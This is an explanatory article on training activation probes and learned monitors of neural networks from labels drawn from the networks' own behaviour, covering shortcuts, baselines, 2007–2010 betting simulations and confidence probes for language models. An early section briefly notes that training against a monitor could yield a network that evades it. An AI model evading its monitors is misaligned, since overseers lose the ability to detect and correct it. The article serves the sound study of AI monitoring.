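# Training a monitor of a neural network on labels taken from that network's own behaviour

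## What a learned monitor is and where its labels come from

A learned monitor is a model trained to predict something about another neural network from that network's internal activity. It might estimate how likely the network's answer is to be right, how long the network will take, or whether it is lying. The network being monitored, called the primary network, does the task itself. In most current work it is a large language model that answers questions or follows instructions. As it processes an input, it computes a long list of numbers at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers, called activations or hidden states, are the monitor's input.

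Monitors of this sort are already in commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes those that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. The alternative, having a second language model read every conversation, can double the running cost. A small monitor adds almost nothing to that cost because it uses activations the primary network has already computed.

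The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It takes one activation vector $h$, multiplies each number in it by a trained weight, adds the results up and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$m(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes as a general tool and compared them to thermometers. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

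Researchers usually freeze the primary network while they train the monitor, for the same reason that a thermometer shouldn't heat the room it measures. Alain and Bengio blocked the training signal from passing back into the network they were measuring. If the monitor's errors could change the primary's weights, training might reduce those errors by making the primary easier to read. If training penalised whatever the monitor detects, it might produce a primary that evades the monitor.

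Some designs also modify the network that the monitor reads. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained a probe together with small add-on weights inside a copy of the language model. The unmodified original supplied the labels, and the modified copy could no longer answer questions.

The drawback of freezing is that a monitor is tied to one version of one network. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models, updated the models and ran the old probes on the new activations. Storing the weights at lower precision did little harm, with about 2% of the probes tested losing 0.05 or more on the standard ranking score. After fine-tuning with small adapters, 43% or more of the probes lost that much.

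### Five kinds of label

To train a monitor, someone has to supply a target value, the label, for every example. Labels come from five places.

| Source of the label | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour scored against an answer key | The primary gives Lyon as the capital of France, the key has Paris, and the label is 0. |
| Behaviour alone | The primary gives the same answer in nine tries out of ten, and the label is 0.9. |
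| The instruction given to the primary | The prompt told the primary to lie, so the label is "deceptive". |
| The primary's own text or activations | The monitor gets activations from mid-paragraph, and the target is the sentence the primary wrote next. |
| Outside labels | A security specialist marks a user's request as an attempted attack, and the label is 1. |

Correctness and consistency labels are both behaviour-derived, meaning that a program computes them from what the primary did. They are easy to collect in large numbers because the primary can always produce more behaviour. Labels from behaviour alone can be computed without knowing the right answer. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) asked a language model each question twice, once neutrally and once with a hint towards a particular answer. Their label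 is 1 if the model chose the hinted answer only when the hint was present. Some of the questions asked whether the narrator of an online anecdote had behaved badly, and an answer key for those would be hard to get.

Answer-key labels can be wrong because the grader that compares each answer with the key can make mistakes. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, had a small language model grade its own answers as correct, wrong or refused. A stricter grader with web search agreed with it substantially but not fully. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that its probes were trained on labels that mark some correct answers as incorrect, and that the grader could not parse nearly 3,000 answers from each of two models. Correcting the mislabelled answers changed the results only slightly (the largest change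 took one miss rate from 0.797 to 0.779). Still, the monitor was trained to predict the grader's verdict, which can differ from whether the answer is right.

### What training converges to

Suppose that many training examples share the same activations $h$, that a fraction $\eta$ of them have label 1, and that the monitor outputs the number $p$ for all of them. With squared loss, the usual penalty, its average error is

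$$\eta(1-p)^2 + (1-\eta)p^2 = \eta(1-\eta) + (p-\eta)^2.$$

The monitor has no influence on $\eta(1-\eta)$. The other term vanishes when $p = \eta$. So the best possible output is the average label among examples with those activations:

$$m^*(h) = E[y \mid h]$$

The appendix of *Dynamics to decision* (2026) gives this proof and shows that cross-entropy, the other common loss, has its minimum at the same place. *cc-Shapley* (2026) states the squared-loss result for any numerical label, such as the number of tokens in an answer.

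This holds in the ideal case, with unlimited data and a monitor flexible enough to represent the average. A linear probe may not be flexible enough. In practice, two examples almost never have exactly the same $h$, so the monitor averages over examples with similar activations.

The $y$ in the formula is whatever the labelling procedure recorded, so the monitor also learns that procedure's quirks. The formula averages over all examples with the same $h$, so training cannot teach the monitor to distinguish cases with the same activations.

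*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) illustrates these limits with probes trained to tell true statements from false ones, using up to a million labels per language model. As the number of labels grew, the error fell and then levelled off near a floor, which was lower for larger models. On an error measure where guessing scores 0.5, the floor was 0.18 for a model with half a billion parameters and 0.056 for one with 72 billion. Getting below a probe's floor took a different primary network or a different type of probe.

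### A thousand questions

Suppose the primary answers 1,000 questions, each several times. On 800 of them it gives the same answer on every attempt, and 700 of these consistent answers are right and 100 are wrong. On the other 200 its answers vary between attempts, and 80 are right and 120 are wrong. A monitor that uses only consistency gives all the consistent answers the same high score and all the inconsistent ones the same low score.

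The standard measure of how well such scores rank examples is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the monitor scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 780 right answers and 220 wrong ones in the example make 171,600 pairs. The monitor orders 84,000 pairs correctly (a firm right answer paired with a wavering wrong one), gets 8,000 backwards and ties on 79,600. Its AUROC is therefore (84,000 + 39,800) / 171,600, or about 0.72.

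Such a monitor is useful for some purposes. Anyone who double-checks the 200 low-scoring answers will find 120 of the 220 errors, along with 80 false alarms. But the other 100 errors get the highest score the monitor can give, so this check misses them.

Whether training on real correctness labels helps depends on the activations. If they look alike for firm true beliefs and firm false ones, then $E[y \mid h]$ is 700/800 = 0.875 for every firm answer, right or wrong, and 80/200 = 0.4 for every wavering one. The order of the scores has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.72 and the same 100 errors get through, even though every label was accurate.

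A calibration check, which compares scores with observed success rates, would not catch the problem, because exactly 87.5% of the answers that score 0.875 are right. As *Beyond calibration* (2022) points out, a calibrated score is only the average of the true probabilities among the cases that share it. The harm from grouping unlike cases under one score is called grouping loss. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) tests language models for it by splitting answers with the same score into sub-groups and comparing their error rates.

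Firm truths and firm errors look at least partly different in a real network. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected wrong answers that a language model repeated, with the same meaning, in all 15 extra samples. It tested how well several detectors could tell these from right answers, across four models and two sets of questions. A score based on the spread of the sampled answers had an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. (It can fall below 0.5 presumably because every wrong answer in this test was perfectly consistent and some of the right ones were not.) Probes on the activations, trained and tested on the same set of questions, reached 0.75 to 0.86, which is well above chance but below the 0.86 to 0.96 that such probes reached on errors that varied between samples.

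So the activations do hold information beyond consistency. However, these probes were trained under favourable conditions. The only wrong answers in their training data were the repeated ones, so the probes could not rely on the rule that consistent answers are right. With an ordinary mixture of errors, a probe can get a good part of the available score by using that rule. Tan and colleagues reached higher scores, between 0.81 and 0.93, by adding a probe on the activations of a different language model reading the same answer, which changes $h$ in the formula.

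AUROC can also be misleading when a monitor is used as an alarm, because it averages over all thresholds, while an alarm runs at one, usually set so that false alarms are rare. In Duan's tests, model updates lowered the AUROC of a monitor for high-stakes prompts by a median of only 0.014, but at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the share of true cases it caught fell by a median of almost 12 percentage points.

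### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. For monitors, it is useful to define a shortcut slightly more narrowly, as a rule that fits the training labels but tracks something other than the property the monitor is named for. In the example above, consistency is a shortcut for correctness. Shortcuts can enter through the input, the output or the labels.

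The input is the most familiar source. Some topics are harder than others, so a monitor can predict errors fairly well by recognising the topic. Kazei describes a similar problem with dates, since many test sets combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the primary's training data ends. On such a set "correct" and "old" are nearly the same label, and a supposed correctness monitor may only be detecting that the question mentions 2025. Kazei's own set of 784 questions therefore includes obscure older facts, which were probably in the primary's training data but which it mostly gets wrong. Outside labels have the same weakness. Wu and Wei found that in many publicly available safety datasets the label can be predicted from the words alone, and they built new datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label.

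The model's output can also be a shortcut to the label. A language model assigns a probability to each token it might write, and anyone running the model can read these probabilities without a monitor. Oldfield and colleagues' monitors, which predict whether a hint or similar intervention changed the answer, reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on four models. A much simpler predictor that used only the gap between the model's scores for its two possible answers reached 0.92 to 0.96. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), output confidence matched or beat activation probes at detecting false answers in every tested model above 410 million parameters.

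When two properties have the same value on every training example, the labels may not determine which one the monitor learns to detect. This is called aliasing, and the truth probes in Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) are an example.

### Baselines and controls

A surface baseline tests how well a suspected shortcut in the input or output predicts the labels. It is a predictor that receives only the visible text or the output probabilities. Only the margin by which the monitor beats this baseline is evidence that reading activations helps.

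Kazei compared every probe with the best of four such baselines, which ranged from simple word counts to one that also received the question's subject area and expected difficulty. For predicting correctness in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, the activations added at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy, which is within the noise. The probe also had an advantage, because it was chosen as the best of 29 layers and the baseline as the best of only four. For Llama 3.2 3B, on two public sets of trivia questions, the activations added 21 to 25 points. We therefore can't assume in advance whether a probe relies only on information in the question.

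Other comparisons are just as mixed. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) studies a monitor that looks for unsafe material missed by a safety classifier. Depending on the classifier and dataset, a text-only control caught 7% to 56% of the missed items, while the activation probe caught 29% to 81% and led by more than 21 percentage points in every case. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations alone predicted correctness about as well (AUROC 0.683) as a baseline that used output probabilities and a few features of the question (0.681). Adding the activations to that baseline raised its score by about 0.05, a gain that the study's pre-set criteria class as unresolved. Two predictors can score equally well while using different information, so it is better to test what the activations add to a baseline than to compare the two separately.

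A probe may also have memorised its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. Their probes read a language model's activations and predicted each word's part of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the probes again. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can only solve it by memorising words. They call the difference between the real score and the control score selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its nearly identical real score is much weaker evidence about the activations.

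*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises the method. The control task ranked one type of probe as the least selective, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper also questions the assumption that activations cannot themselves encode a random labelling.

Later work often shuffles the labels among examples instead. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a running count is odd or even were almost perfect on the real labels and stayed at 50% on shuffled ones. This test rules out memorisation but not shortcuts. A full shuffle breaks every link to the label, including the link with topic, so a monitor that relies only on the topic will still pass.

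Shuffling the labels can reveal that a probe relies on a shortcut only if the shuffle preserves the link between the shortcut and the labels. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state taken from a chain of reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the chain work more often, so one control shuffles labels only among states from the same position. A probe that used only the position would do equally well on the real and the shuffled labels. The paper's probes all did better on the real ones, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one language model and 0.26 for another.

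The same test works on the thousand questions. The monitor that reads only consistency scores 0.72 both before and after the labels "right" and "wrong" are shuffled separately within the 800 firm answers and the 200 wavering ones.

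## A second network that bets on the first: the 2007 simulations

An early monitor trained on another network's right and wrong answers came out of research on consciousness. In *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007) used a network that Hinton described in 1986 as their example. Hinton trained it to complete statements about an English and an Italian family, such as "Maria's husband is...". Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate nationality, but some of the hidden units (those between input and output) came to respond to it.

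The network could use this information only to complete statements about the families. Cleeremans and colleagues borrow a phrase from Clark and Karmiloff-Smith to describe this: the knowledge was in the network but not for the network. To remedy this, they fed the hidden activations to another network and trained it to use them. The design follows higher-order thought theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious when its owner has a thought about being in it. Cleeremans and colleagues thought consciousness also required a system to care what happens to it, and they held that no artificial system of the time did.

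### Reconstructing the primary

In one of the paper's two simulations, the primary network learned to recognise the digits 0 to 9. It had 20 input units for the shape of the digit, 5 hidden units and 10 output units, one per digit. After each digit, the simulation copied the five hidden activations into a monitor with 35 outputs, which was trained to reproduce the state of every unit in the primary (20 + 5 + 10). Some monitors had 10 hidden units and others had 5. Both networks trained at the same time for 1,000 epochs, each a single pass through the ten digits.

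Cleeremans and colleagues compared the two networks by dividing each one's error by its error before training. The primary network improved faster at first, but after 50 to 100 epochs the monitor had the lower relative error. The gap then slowly narrowed, and the primary eventually overtook the monitor with 5 hidden units but not the one with 10.

Cleeremans and colleagues concluded that the primary's hidden activations had become stable enough for another network to learn from them while the primary's error was still about 40% of its starting value. They also say that the monitor extracted information that was not available to the primary. The curves are weak evidence for that, because the two networks had different tasks. The primary had to learn which digit each shape stands for. Of the monitor's 35 targets, 5 were its own inputs, 10 were output activations that the primary computed from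 those same five numbers, and the other 20 formed only ten different patterns, all of which the monitor saw in every epoch.

Reconstruction also needs no answer key. If the primary mistakes a 3 for an 8, the monitor scores best by reproducing the mistake, so a perfect reconstruction says nothing about whether the primary is right. (Some recent monitors that describe a language model's activations in sentences also train by reconstruction.)

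### Betting on the primary

The other simulation did use an answer key. It copied a method that Persaud, McLeod and Cowey had just introduced for measuring awareness in people. Participants make a decision and then bet high or low that it was right. If they decide well but bet badly, the experimenters infer that they are using knowledge they aren't aware of having.

The primary network again recognised digits, this time with 7 input units (the segments of a digital watch display), 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. Its hidden units fed a monitor with 100 hidden units and two outputs, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. The monitor's training label was "high" if the primary had named the digit correctly and "low" otherwise. Cleeremans (2011) describes the simulation in more detail and says that betting here does not differ substantially from stating confidence. Developers have since used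 the same kind of label to train language models to predict their own accuracy.

The primary's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was 0.15. The monitor's was 0.1 in a "high awareness" condition and $10^{-7}$ in a "low awareness" condition. Cleeremans and colleagues trained ten networks for 200 epochs and averaged the results.

The primary network improved steadily and ended at 100% correct. The monitor bet well at first, got worse until about epoch 40, when it won only half its bets, and then improved again. The slow monitor showed a weaker version of the same U-shaped curve. At its learning rate of $10^{-7}$, 200 passes through ten digits can barely change the slow monitor's weights, so the changes in its bets presumably came mostly from changes in the hidden units it read.

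Cleeremans interprets epoch 40 as a stage of unconscious knowledge, because the primary network's accuracy was well above its chance level of 10% while the second network's bets were at chance. After that the two rose together, which he takes to reflect a shift to conscious processing, although there is a simpler explanation for the whole curve.

### Always betting high

If a primary network is right 90% of the time, a monitor that always bets high, whatever the activations, wins 90% of its bets. Its AUROC is only 0.5 because it gives every answer the same score. A monitor that takes this base-rate shortcut has learned the primary network's overall accuracy but can't tell which answers are right.

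In the 2007 simulation the base rate also moved. The label for a digit depends on what the primary answers, and the primary was still learning. The same image of a 7 could carry the label "low" at epoch 20 and "high" at epoch 60. Write $a_t$ for the share of digits that the primary gets right at epoch $t$. That is also the share of labels that are "high". Always betting low wins a share $1-a_t$ of the bets, and always betting high wins $a_t$. A monitor that bets low on everything until the primary reaches 50% and high on everything afterwards wins

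$$\max(a_t,\ 1-a_t).$$

With ten digits, $a_t$ starts near 10%, so this strategy wins about 90% of its bets at first. Its win rate falls to 50% when the primary is right half the time, then climbs to 100% by the end. The win rate therefore follows a U-shaped curve even though the monitor never distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

The published results fit this closely. Cleeremans and colleagues report that the monitors mostly bet low in the early epochs and high later. They did worst when the primary was right half the time. Only at that point does neither constant bet have an advantage, so monitors that could pick out the errors should have stayed above 50%, but these did not. After epoch 40 their winnings rose in parallel with the primary's accuracy, as they would for monitors that always bet high.

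The monitor may still have learned to tell some right answers from wrong ones later on, but the share of bets won cannot show whether it did. That would require separate counts of the bets on right answers and on wrong ones. Even these counts would not help by the end of training, because the primary no longer made errors and AUROC cannot be calculated without at least one.

As the primary learns, its base rate of correct answers changes, and so do its hidden activations for a given digit. The monitor therefore also has to keep relearning what the activations look like and which label goes with them. Most researchers now freeze the primary, which keeps the activations and labels fixed. Freezing doesn't remove the base-rate shortcut, because if the frozen network is right 90% of the time, the monitor is still rewarded for always betting high.

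Because there are only ten digits, the monitor could also base its bets on which digit is shown. If the primary can recognise a 1 but not yet an 8, the monitor can bet correctly by identifying the digit. A network that saw only the seven display segments could do the same.

### The 2010 networks

In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) built three simulations of experiments by Persaud and colleagues. In two of them, they dealt with the input shortcut by changing what the monitor reads. The primary in these two learned to reproduce its own input. A layer of comparator units with fixed connections subtracted the primary's output from its input, unit by unit, and the monitor bet based on the differences. Such a comparator only works if the right answer is already in the input, so it could not have monitored the 2007 digit recogniser.

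One of the two simulations modelled an experiment in which people learn to recognise letter strings that follow hidden rules. Pasquali and colleagues first trained the monitor on random patterns, half of which the primary had been trained to reproduce. They then reset the primary, froze the monitor and trained the primary on the letter strings. The monitor had never trained on these strings, so it could not have memorised which ones the primary gets right.

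The other simulation modelled blindsight, a condition in which patients with brain damage can locate objects that they report not seeing. Here the monitor and the primary network learned together, and were then tested on inputs with added noise to imitate faint stimuli.

Pasquali and colleagues published how often the networks bet high and low on right and wrong answers, so we can check for the base-rate shortcut. When there are only two possible bets, AUROC is the average of the share of right answers that got a high bet and the share of wrong answers that got a low one. For faint stimuli, the networks bet high on 29 of every 78.5 right answers (37%) and low on 19.5 of every 21.5 wrong ones (91%), so the AUROC is about 0.64. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation for all four conditions.

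| Condition | Primary correct | Bets won | Won by always betting high | AUROC of the bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight, faint stimuli | 78.5% | 48.5% | 78.5% | 0.64 |
| Blindsight, clear stimuli | 80% | 66% | 80% | 0.70 |
| Letter strings, short training | 72% | 56% | 72% | 0.60 |
| Letter strings, long training | 98% | 65% | 98% | 0.70 |

In every row, the monitor won fewer bets than it would have by always betting high, but its bets carried some information about which answers were right. The last AUROC is rough because it depends on the 2% of answers that were wrong. Even so, these monitors were clearly not using the base-rate shortcut, and the number of bets won understates how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

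The monitor for the letter strings bet low 36% of the time after long training, when only 2% of answers were wrong. This may be because errors were much more common when the monitor was trained. If the primary mostly succeeded on the random patterns it had learned and failed on the others, about half of its answers were wrong during that training, and a monitor frozen afterwards would bet low too often on a test where errors were rare. Such a change in the error rate can leave a monitor's ranking of answers accurate but make its threshold wrong.

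Pasquali and colleagues described the betting on faint stimuli as being at chance and compared it with the patient's. Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues (2012), in *Higher order thoughts in action*, later repeated the simulation and separated the monitor's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its general tendency to bet low. With faint stimuli the ability was intact and the monitor was simply too cautious. The patient's own bets look different. He bet high on 12 of 74 right answers and 6 of 26 wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.47. So the network and the patient both bet badly, but apparently for different reasons. (Timmermans and colleagues point to later experiments with finer rating scales, in which such patients also seemed to be overcautious and not insensitive.)

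The letter-string simulation tested the networks after every block of training. As the primary network learned, the monitor got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, even though the monitor's own weights were frozen. The improvement must have come from the differences the monitor took as input, which became more informative.

The third 2010 simulation kept the 2007 design, with a monitor that reads the primary's hidden units and learns alongside it. The primary chose cards from four decks with different chances of winning, and the monitor bet on whether each card would win. The betting lagged behind the card choices when the learning rate was low. When the rate was high, the betting followed them closely, as it did in people the experimenters had asked about their strategy. The base rate of wins can also shift here as the primary learns to pick better cards, so these curves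 are open to the same doubt as those of 2007.

None of these monitors could influence the primary, and all bet in a single step. Timmermans and colleagues list both as limitations. In the thesis *Metacognitive Architecture for Perceptual and Social Systems*, Vargas Mazuera (2025) addressed the single-step limitation by rebuilding the blindsight and letter-string networks with activations that build up gradually. Vargas Mazuera used 500 random starting points per setting, where Pasquali and colleagues had used 15 networks, and reports better results than a baseline without these additions.

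### Training without an answer key

Scoring a bet requires knowing the correct answer, which a machine that perceives the world often doesn't have. Cleeremans gives hallucination as an example. If something directly activates a digit recogniser's hidden units in the pattern that a 9 normally produces, the network answers "9" as if it had seen one. A monitor that had learned which inputs go with which hidden patterns could detect that the input was missing.

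Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Sentience*, propose monitors that would each read one layer of a perceptual network and output the probability that the layer's activations correctly represent the world. The paper is a sketch without experiments, but it suggests several sources of training labels.

One is averaging over time. If errors come from random noise inside the network, the average of many noisy activations is a good estimate of the correct one, and the monitor can learn to recognise activations that are far from it. Suppose that the activations at time $t$ are

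$$h_t = s + b + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $s$ is the correct representation, $b$ is an error that is always there and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with an average of zero. Over many time steps the noise cancels out and the average approaches $s + b$. The constant error is still in it. A monitor trained this way would detect unusual activations and miss any mistake that the network makes every time, just as a monitor that relies on output consistency misses the 100 firm errors in the thousand questions.

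Demin and colleagues also suggest checking one sense against another, or moving to see whether an object behaves as expected. These checks could expose a constant error, as long as the other sense doesn't share it.

Where no such check is available, they propose using prediction error. A network predicts the next activations from past ones, and the monitor assigns lower reliability when the prediction turns out to be poor:

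$$\text{prediction error} = \lVert h(S_t) - \hat{h}(S_t) \rVert^2$$

Here $h(S_t)$ is the actual representation of the signal $S$ at time $t$ and $\hat{h}(S_t)$ is the predicted one. The reasoning is that signals from the outside world are often more predictable than hallucinations caused by random noise. That is plausible for noise, but a predictable signal can still be false, such as a hallucination that never changes, and an unpredictable one can be real, such as an object that suddenly comes into view.

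A later experiment tested a different kind of prediction error as a measure of confidence. *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (2026) used predictive coding networks, which adjust their internal values over several steps to reduce the mismatch between what each layer predicts and what it receives. The project's original, pre-registered hypothesis was that the way these errors changed over the steps would predict whether an answer was right better than a single pass through the network could. But the internal values moved by only about 0.0001 on average over 13 steps, so there was almost no change in the errors for a monitor to use.

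## Confidence trained on the model's own accuracy

The betting networks of 2007 and 2010 learned from a label with two values, right or wrong. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) used a graded label in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*. An image classifier assigns a probability to each of its $K$ classes and answers with the most probable one. Developers often use that highest probability as a confidence score, but it tends to be high for wrong answers too. Corbière and colleagues instead used the probability of the correct class as the label, and called it the true-class probability. The answer is right if this probability is above 1/2, because no other class can have more, and wrong if it is below $1/K$, because some other class must have more.

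Computing the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class requires knowing the correct class, so Corbière and colleagues trained a small network to estimate this probability from the classifier's features. They first kept the classifier frozen, then fine-tuned a copy of its feature layers for the monitor alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the monitor distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.915 for the classifier's highest probability. They also explained why the spread of the classifier's probabilities is a poor guide to errors. The spread is the same whether the classifier gives 65% to the right class and 35% to a wrong one, or the reverse.

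Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models on a similar label. Their models answered each question 30 times, and the share of correct answers became the target. They added an output for the prediction and fine-tuned the whole network, so the monitor was a retrained version of the primary. It predicted success from the question alone. The label can overstate what a model knows, because lucky guesses count as correct. For example, a model asked for any composite number between 1 and 100 is right about three times in four if it picks at random.

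After training on trivia, the largest monitor had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.69 on Python programming tasks and 0.61 on completing stories. Adding those tasks to the training data raised the last two scores to 0.88 and 0.85. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained monitor ranked questions well (AUROC 0.93), but its probabilities were badly calibrated.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) created training labels without an answer key. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped two answers together if each implied the other. The spread of answers over these groups is called semantic entropy. They labelled each question as high or low in semantic entropy and trained linear probes on a frozen model to predict the label from a single answer. One of their four question sets had many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings,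 so a probe could do well there just by recognising the question type.

Kossen and colleagues then used these probes to detect wrong answers. The probes did about as well as probes trained on correctness when tested on their training tasks, and better on tasks left out of training, by an average of 2 to 10 AUROC points depending on the model, even though their labels ignored correctness. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may be easier to read from activations than correctness is. They also suspect that correctness probes learn things specific to their training data, such as which subjects the model is good at.

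### An adapted copy as the monitor

Yax and colleagues trained monitors to predict accuracy and then checked whether the predictions followed accuracy or consistency. They used ten open-weight language models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and three sources of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro (about 12,000 questions on academic subjects), MedMCQA (about 120,000 on medicine) and 120,000 sums generated by a program. MMLU-Pro and the sums each came in versions with four and ten options, for a total of five datasets.

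Yax and colleagues kept whole topics out of training. For example, the MedMCQA training set had no questions on ophthalmology, physiology or skin, and the arithmetic training set had no multiplication by a single digit. They chose these topics so that each model was about as accurate on the test questions as on the training questions.

The monitor is the adapted copy of the primary described in the first section, trained on labels from the unmodified primary. Its add-on weights are low-rank adapters (small trainable matrices), and a linear probe reads the output of its last layer. The monitor receives the question, the options and an instruction to estimate its chance of being right, but not the primary's answer.

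Training the adapters changes the copy's activations, so it can create information there that the probe would not find in the frozen primary. Both $m$ and $h$ in the formula $m^*(h) = E[y \mid h]$ are now trainable. The results therefore show what a language model can learn to compute about the primary, and a probe on the primary's own activations might do worse.

For each question, Yax and colleagues computed two numbers from the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ that the original model gives to the $M$ options. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option, which makes it Corbière and colleagues' true-class probability under another name:

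$$\text{Acc} = p_{\text{correct}}$$

Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

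The training loss was the squared difference between the monitor's output and Acc, so consistency played no part in the labels. It can still be the best available predictor. Imagine a monitor that can tell how concentrated the original's probabilities are but not which option is correct. If the original is well calibrated, option $i$ is correct with probability $p_i$, and the accuracy is then also $p_i$. The monitor's best output is the average:

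$$E[\text{Acc}] = \sum_i p_i^2 \;\geq\; \frac{1}{M}$$

In the example this comes to 0.94, which is nearly right when the favoured option is correct and far too high when it isn't. Under this formula, such a monitor would also never predict an accuracy below chance, even though the true accuracy is often close to zero.

### Medicine and arithmetic

Before training, Yax and colleagues asked each model to state its chance of being right as a percentage. Across models and datasets, these percentages had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the test questions, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. After training, the monitors' outputs had a correlation of 0.73, and the correlation was higher than before for every model on every dataset.

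These two figures overstate the effect of training, because the measurement method also changed from a written percentage to a probe. The written baseline was also rather crude, since even the chat models received the question as raw text, without their usual chat format, and had only five tokens to reply. A fairer baseline might well be above 0.04, although nothing suggests it would come near 0.73.

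On medical questions, the monitor for Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models, behaved much like the imaginary monitor above. Its output correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Plotted against accuracy, its scores formed a U. They were high for questions that the original model reliably got right, lower for those it got right only some of the time, and high again for many that it reliably got wrong. The monitor never predicted less than 25%, which is the chance level with four options.

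On four-option arithmetic the pattern reversed. The monitor's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, and this time the plot against consistency curved. This monitor gave low scores to sums that the original model reliably got wrong.

To compare all the models, Yax and colleagues took the correlation of the monitor's output with accuracy and subtracted its correlation with consistency. A positive difference means the output follows accuracy more closely than consistency. On the test topics of their own datasets, monitors trained on medicine or MMLU-Pro averaged −0.12, and those trained on arithmetic averaged +0.27.

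### What carries over to other questions

Accuracy might simply be easy to predict in arithmetic, but the arithmetic test questions were also unusually close to the training questions. Multiplying by a one-digit number is similar to multiplying by a two-digit number, whereas ophthalmology and surgery are separate fields. Yax and colleagues tested every monitor on all five datasets to distinguish between these explanations.

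| Trained on | Tested on | Difference, probe at the end | Difference, probe in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| Arithmetic | Medicine and MMLU-Pro | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Medicine or MMLU-Pro | All five datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

The third column shows that monitors trained on arithmetic switched to following consistency when the subject changed. Monitors trained on the other subjects followed consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic. So a monitor has to be trained on arithmetic to predict accuracy there.

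Yax and colleagues also measured distance question by question. A separate embedding model turned each question into a list of 1,024 numbers, in such a way that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance of a test question is its average distance from the 100 nearest training questions. They then compared two errors for each question, the gap between the monitor's output and accuracy and the gap between its output and consistency:

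$$\Delta e = |\text{Acc} - m| - |\text{Con} - m|$$

A negative $\Delta e$ means that the output is closer to accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions and five training sets, $\Delta e$ rose with distance, with a correlation of 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation in $\Delta e$.

I would trust the cross-dataset table more than this correlation. When the original gives each of four options 25%, accuracy is 0.25 and consistency is 0. A monitor with information only about consistency should output 0.25, and $\Delta e$ would count it as following accuracy. Yax and colleagues also averaged accuracy, consistency and the monitor's output over all ten models before computing $\Delta e$, so each point describes the ten models together. The sums are worded almost identically, so the embedding model may place them close together whatever numbers they contain.

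The order of learning is informative too. On medicine and MMLU-Pro, the monitors started to follow consistency early in training, on both the training and the test questions. With more training they came to predict accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but continued to follow consistency on the test topics. That is what memorising the answers to individual questions looks like. (For this experiment, Yax and colleagues went through the medical questions eight times. In the main one they went through them once.)

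The last layer of a language model contains everything needed to produce the output probabilities, and consistency is easy to compute from them. The probe might therefore have detected consistency only because it was next to the output. To check this, Yax and colleagues trained new monitors with the probe halfway through the network and adapters of twice the rank, which kept the number of trainable weights the same. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but the monitors' outputs tracked consistency on medicine and MMLU-Pro as before.

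The accuracy tracking on arithmetic mostly disappeared, as the last column of the table shows. The correlation between distance and $\Delta e$ also fell, to 0.07. Yax and colleagues conclude that consistency doesn't just leak back from the output and that predicting accuracy may need information from later layers.

### A shortcut or the signal that generalises?

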